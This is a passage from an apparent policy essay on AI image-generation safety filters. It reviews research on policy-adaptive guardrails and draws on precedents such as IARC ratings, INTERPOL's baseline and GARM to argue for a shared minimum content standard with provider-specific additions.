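Providers might not need common definitions if one filter could apply any definition they gave it. An ordinary classifier learns its categories during training, so a company that changes its rule on leotards has to retrain it. A policy-adaptive filter, usually a model that processes both text and pictures, receives the written policy with each picture and checks whether the picture breaks it. The company can therefore change the rule by editing the policy text.

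Such a filter could check the Venus against Midjourney's rules for one user and Stability AI's for another. It could also show the student in advance which services would accept her request.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tested how well filters work when the policy changes. They took unsafe pictures from an existing test and used Google's Nano Banana to make a safe copy of each, changing as little as possible. In one pair, a weapon became a camera. Because the pictures in each pair are so similar, a filter can't succeed just by recognising the general scene.

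The researchers then had Google's Gemini write five policies, from extremely permissive to extremely strict, and people labelled the same 62 pairs under each one. The most permissive policy allowed every picture. The strictest, written for an imaginary religious state, prohibited kissing and nude statues, and people labelled 59% of the pictures unsafe under it.

The scores below are the percentage of correct answers for the most permissive policy and F1 scores for the others. An F1 score is high only if a filter catches most of the prohibited pictures and most of the pictures it flags are prohibited. All four rows show versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba.

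| Version of the model | Most permissive | Low strictness | Moderate | High strictness | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Trained to imitate answers under the most permissive policy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained to imitate answers under the strictest policy | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Piao and colleagues' best version | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 |

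The model trained on the most permissive policy learned to label everything safe. Training on the strictest policy did much less damage, though the model became slightly worse at applying the two loosest policies.

Piao and colleagues trained their own version by rewarding correct judgments under a given policy instead of having it copy answers. It scored 49.43 overall, compared with 48.68 for the model with no extra training, which is a very small gain on a test with 62 pairs. On another test that used only OpenAI's policy, the full version raised the score from 41.7 to 72.2. The training clearly helped the model recognise unsafe pictures, but there is little sign that it helped the model switch between policies.

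Even the higher scores in the table are less impressive than they look. Under the strictest policy, a filter that flagged every picture would score about 74, beating both the untrained model and Piao and colleagues' best version. The moderate policy most resembles a real provider's, since it bans pornography but allows classical nudes and medical diagrams, and no version in the table scored above 41 on it.

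QwenGuard, a specialised filter, flagged an antique revolver in what looked like a museum case, even though the policy it was given expressly allowed guns in historical displays. It had learned to treat guns as unsafe and didn't apply the exception.

*SafeVision*'s filter also reads a written policy, and its results are better. It assigned 91.3% of pictures to the right category on its own 15-category test, and 71.4% and 79.5% on two sets that other researchers had labelled with their own categories. None of these tests involved judging the same picture under conflicting rules, which a filter shared by Midjourney and Adobe would have to do.

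All these filters are small models, chosen partly for speed, and today's strongest models would probably follow a policy much more closely. More specific instructions also help. When Zhang and colleagues gave a small model only the definition of a category, it recognised 71.0% of risky pictures on average. When they described the specific risky elements to look for, it recognised 91.8%. For illegal trade, the figure rose from 2.4% to 86.0%. The detailed descriptions came from annotations of the test prompts, so the model had a lot of help it wouldn't have in ordinary use.

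A better model couldn't make up for a vague policy. Gemini's five policies gave examples of safe and unsafe pictures for each rule, but most providers' policies don't. A filter applying Adobe's ban on "explicit nudity" would have to infer what Adobe meant.

### Three precedents

The International Age Rating Coalition comes closest to what image providers would need. Video game rating bodies from different parts of the world set it up so that developers of digital games wouldn't have to apply to each body separately. A developer fills in one questionnaire about content such as violence, nudity and gambling. Software then turns the answers into a different rating for each region, because each rating body decides how much weight to give each answer. The same cartoon blood might raise a game's age limit in one country and make no difference in another.

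The rating bodies therefore describe games in the same way but set their own limits, so they didn't have to agree on whether Americans are too relaxed about violence or Germans too strict.

Image generation is harder than rating games in two ways. First, a developer describes a finished game once and can correct a mistake later, but image services handle so many requests that software would have to answer the questions. Second, age ratings mostly decide who may buy a game, whereas a provider's rule decides whether an image is made. A wrong answer might put a game in the wrong age group, but it would leave the nurse without her diagram.

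The classification of child sexual abuse images shows that countries can also agree on a definition, at least for the worst material. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has a "baseline" category for images that practically every country treats as illegal. Police forces and companies can exchange digital fingerprints of these images without first comparing national laws. Many American technology companies use a scheme that sorts illegal images into four grades, according to the child's apparent stage of development and whether the image shows a sexual act. Companies with somewhat different policies can then use the same lists of fingerprints.

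This agreement depends on a narrow baseline, which covers images of real prepubescent children but leaves out older teenagers and wholly generated images. Image providers' written policies all go further. If providers adopted INTERPOL's baseline as their common minimum, it would not cover most of the material their own systems could produce.

Advertisers tried something broader in 2019, when the World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). GARM wrote common definitions for content that brands might not want to appear beside. Its framework had a "floor" of content that no advertising should support. Above the floor, it graded content as high, medium or low risk, and each advertiser could choose how much risk to accept. As written, the framework was very close to a shared minimum with local additions.

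X sued in August 2024, alleging that advertisers had used GARM to organise an illegal boycott. The federation closed GARM within days, saying the allegations had drained its resources. MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit* (2026) reports that the two sides settled in July 2026, and its headline mentions a pledge "not to restart it", presumably GARM.

X's dispute with the advertisers themselves continues despite the settlement. A court dismissed X's case against them, and X has appealed. The US Justice Department supports reviving X's claims against ten advertisers, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands argue that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Elon Musk bought it, as Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* reports.

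The suit concerns an alleged agreement to withhold business, not the wording of GARM's categories. Image providers would probably face less legal risk if they agreed only on how to describe gore than if they agreed not to sell pictures of it. But GARM closed long before any court ruled on the claims, so a standards body with little money might not survive even a weak lawsuit. A standard would also badly need the cooperation of xAI, which now belongs to the same company as X.

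### A shared minimum with local additions

These precedents suggest a standard with three parts. Providers would agree on common terms for describing pictures and on a short list of pictures that none of them allows. Each provider would then publish its additional rules in those terms.

The description could work like the questionnaire for games:

- Which parts of the body are bare, and does the picture show a sexual act?
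- Does it show blood, open wounds or severed body parts?
- Could a viewer mistake it for a photograph?
- Could a viewer identify a real person in it?
- Does anyone in it appear to be under 18?

The student's Venus has bare breasts but no sexual act, blood, photographic realism, real person or child. Midjourney could publish a rule that bare breasts alone are enough for a refusal, and Stability AI could publish a rule that they aren't. The student would then know which provider to use before paying for a subscription. Purpose and consent would need separate questions, with a note that the provider is relying on the user's answers.

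The short list of prohibited images could start with sexual images of children, whether real or generated, and realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people who haven't consented. All the large providers already prohibit most of this in some form, so a common ban would barely affect honest users. It would help most at services that are careless now.

A common description would also make independent tests fairer, because a researcher could report how often each model's images showed blood and, separately, how often they broke the provider's own rules.

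The hard part is agreeing on what the minimum should cover. Laws on intimate images list different parts of the body, and most wouldn't cover the bikini edit. If the minimum covered only what everyone already accepts, the woman in the winter coat would probably get no protection from it and would depend on each provider's additions. If it covered any edit that sexualises a real person, as SpaceXSI's policy roughly does, it would protect her, but providers would have to decide what counts as sexualising. The broader version seems better because she bears the harm of a narrow rule, but it would be harder to agree on and enforce.

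### The case against any standard

Critics could object that even a description reflects somebody's norms. For example, a questionnaire that covers women's nipples but not men's already reflects a position on nudity. Raters also disagree about what a picture shows, so the same question could get different answers. Asking about everyone's nipples would remove the first problem and let each provider decide whether the difference between men and women matters. Raters would still disagree, but the standard could require providers to publish the disagreement instead of reporting only an average.

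A fixed list can also miss new kinds of harm. Piao and colleagues criticise *AIR-Bench 2024* because a company can choose from its 314 categories but can't add a risk that isn't there. A forged bank record would pass every question in the list above. Providers could revise the questions regularly, as MLCommons revises its tests, but a committee of rivals will usually move more slowly than a single company. That is a good reason to keep the common part small and let providers add rules whenever they like.

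The services that do the most harm, such as websites built to undress people in photos, are also the least likely to adopt a standard. A standard could still influence them indirectly, because app stores, payment companies and courts could refer to it. But that influence is also a danger, because a government that wanted to suppress satire would find it easier to press for one addition to a common list than to persuade seven companies separately. Keeping political and religious images out of the minimum would reduce this danger, but each provider would then decide for itself whether to allow the Diwali card and the magazine's caricature.

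A standard might also spread shared weaknesses, though less so if companies kept their own filters.

The most serious challenge to a standard taxonomy is OpenAI's move from "raw taxonomy-matching" to judging outcomes. Under this approach, what could happen if people saw a picture matters more than whether it belongs under "violence". A fake photograph of a massacre in a current war could start a riot and the museum's painting could not, even though the two might show exactly the same wounds.

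*SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues for judging pictures instead of requests, because people judge whether an image is safe only after seeing it, and a worrying prompt can produce a harmless picture. The system it describes edits unsafe pictures until they are acceptable instead of refusing the request. On one set of prompts, the system wrongly rejected 0.13% of safe pictures, compared with 31.42% for an output filter. These figures support checking the outcome, but the system still needs content policies for each category to decide which pictures to edit.

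OpenAI still reports its September 2026 results under nine categories, because a single figure for harm wouldn't show whether the failures were mostly gore or mostly sexual deepfakes. Judging outcomes also requires deciding what counts as harm, and outsiders can check that decision only if the company publishes it. If OpenAI keeps its judgments internal, users will find it even harder to learn why it blocked their pictures.

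Five of OpenAI's nine categories have nearly the same names as categories in *SafeVision*: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and political content. But *SafeVision* counts any picture of an election as political and therefore unsafe, so a picture of an ordinary polling station could count as a failure under its definition and a success under OpenAI's. Providers could easily agree to use the word "political", but their results would not be comparable until they also agreed on what it covers.
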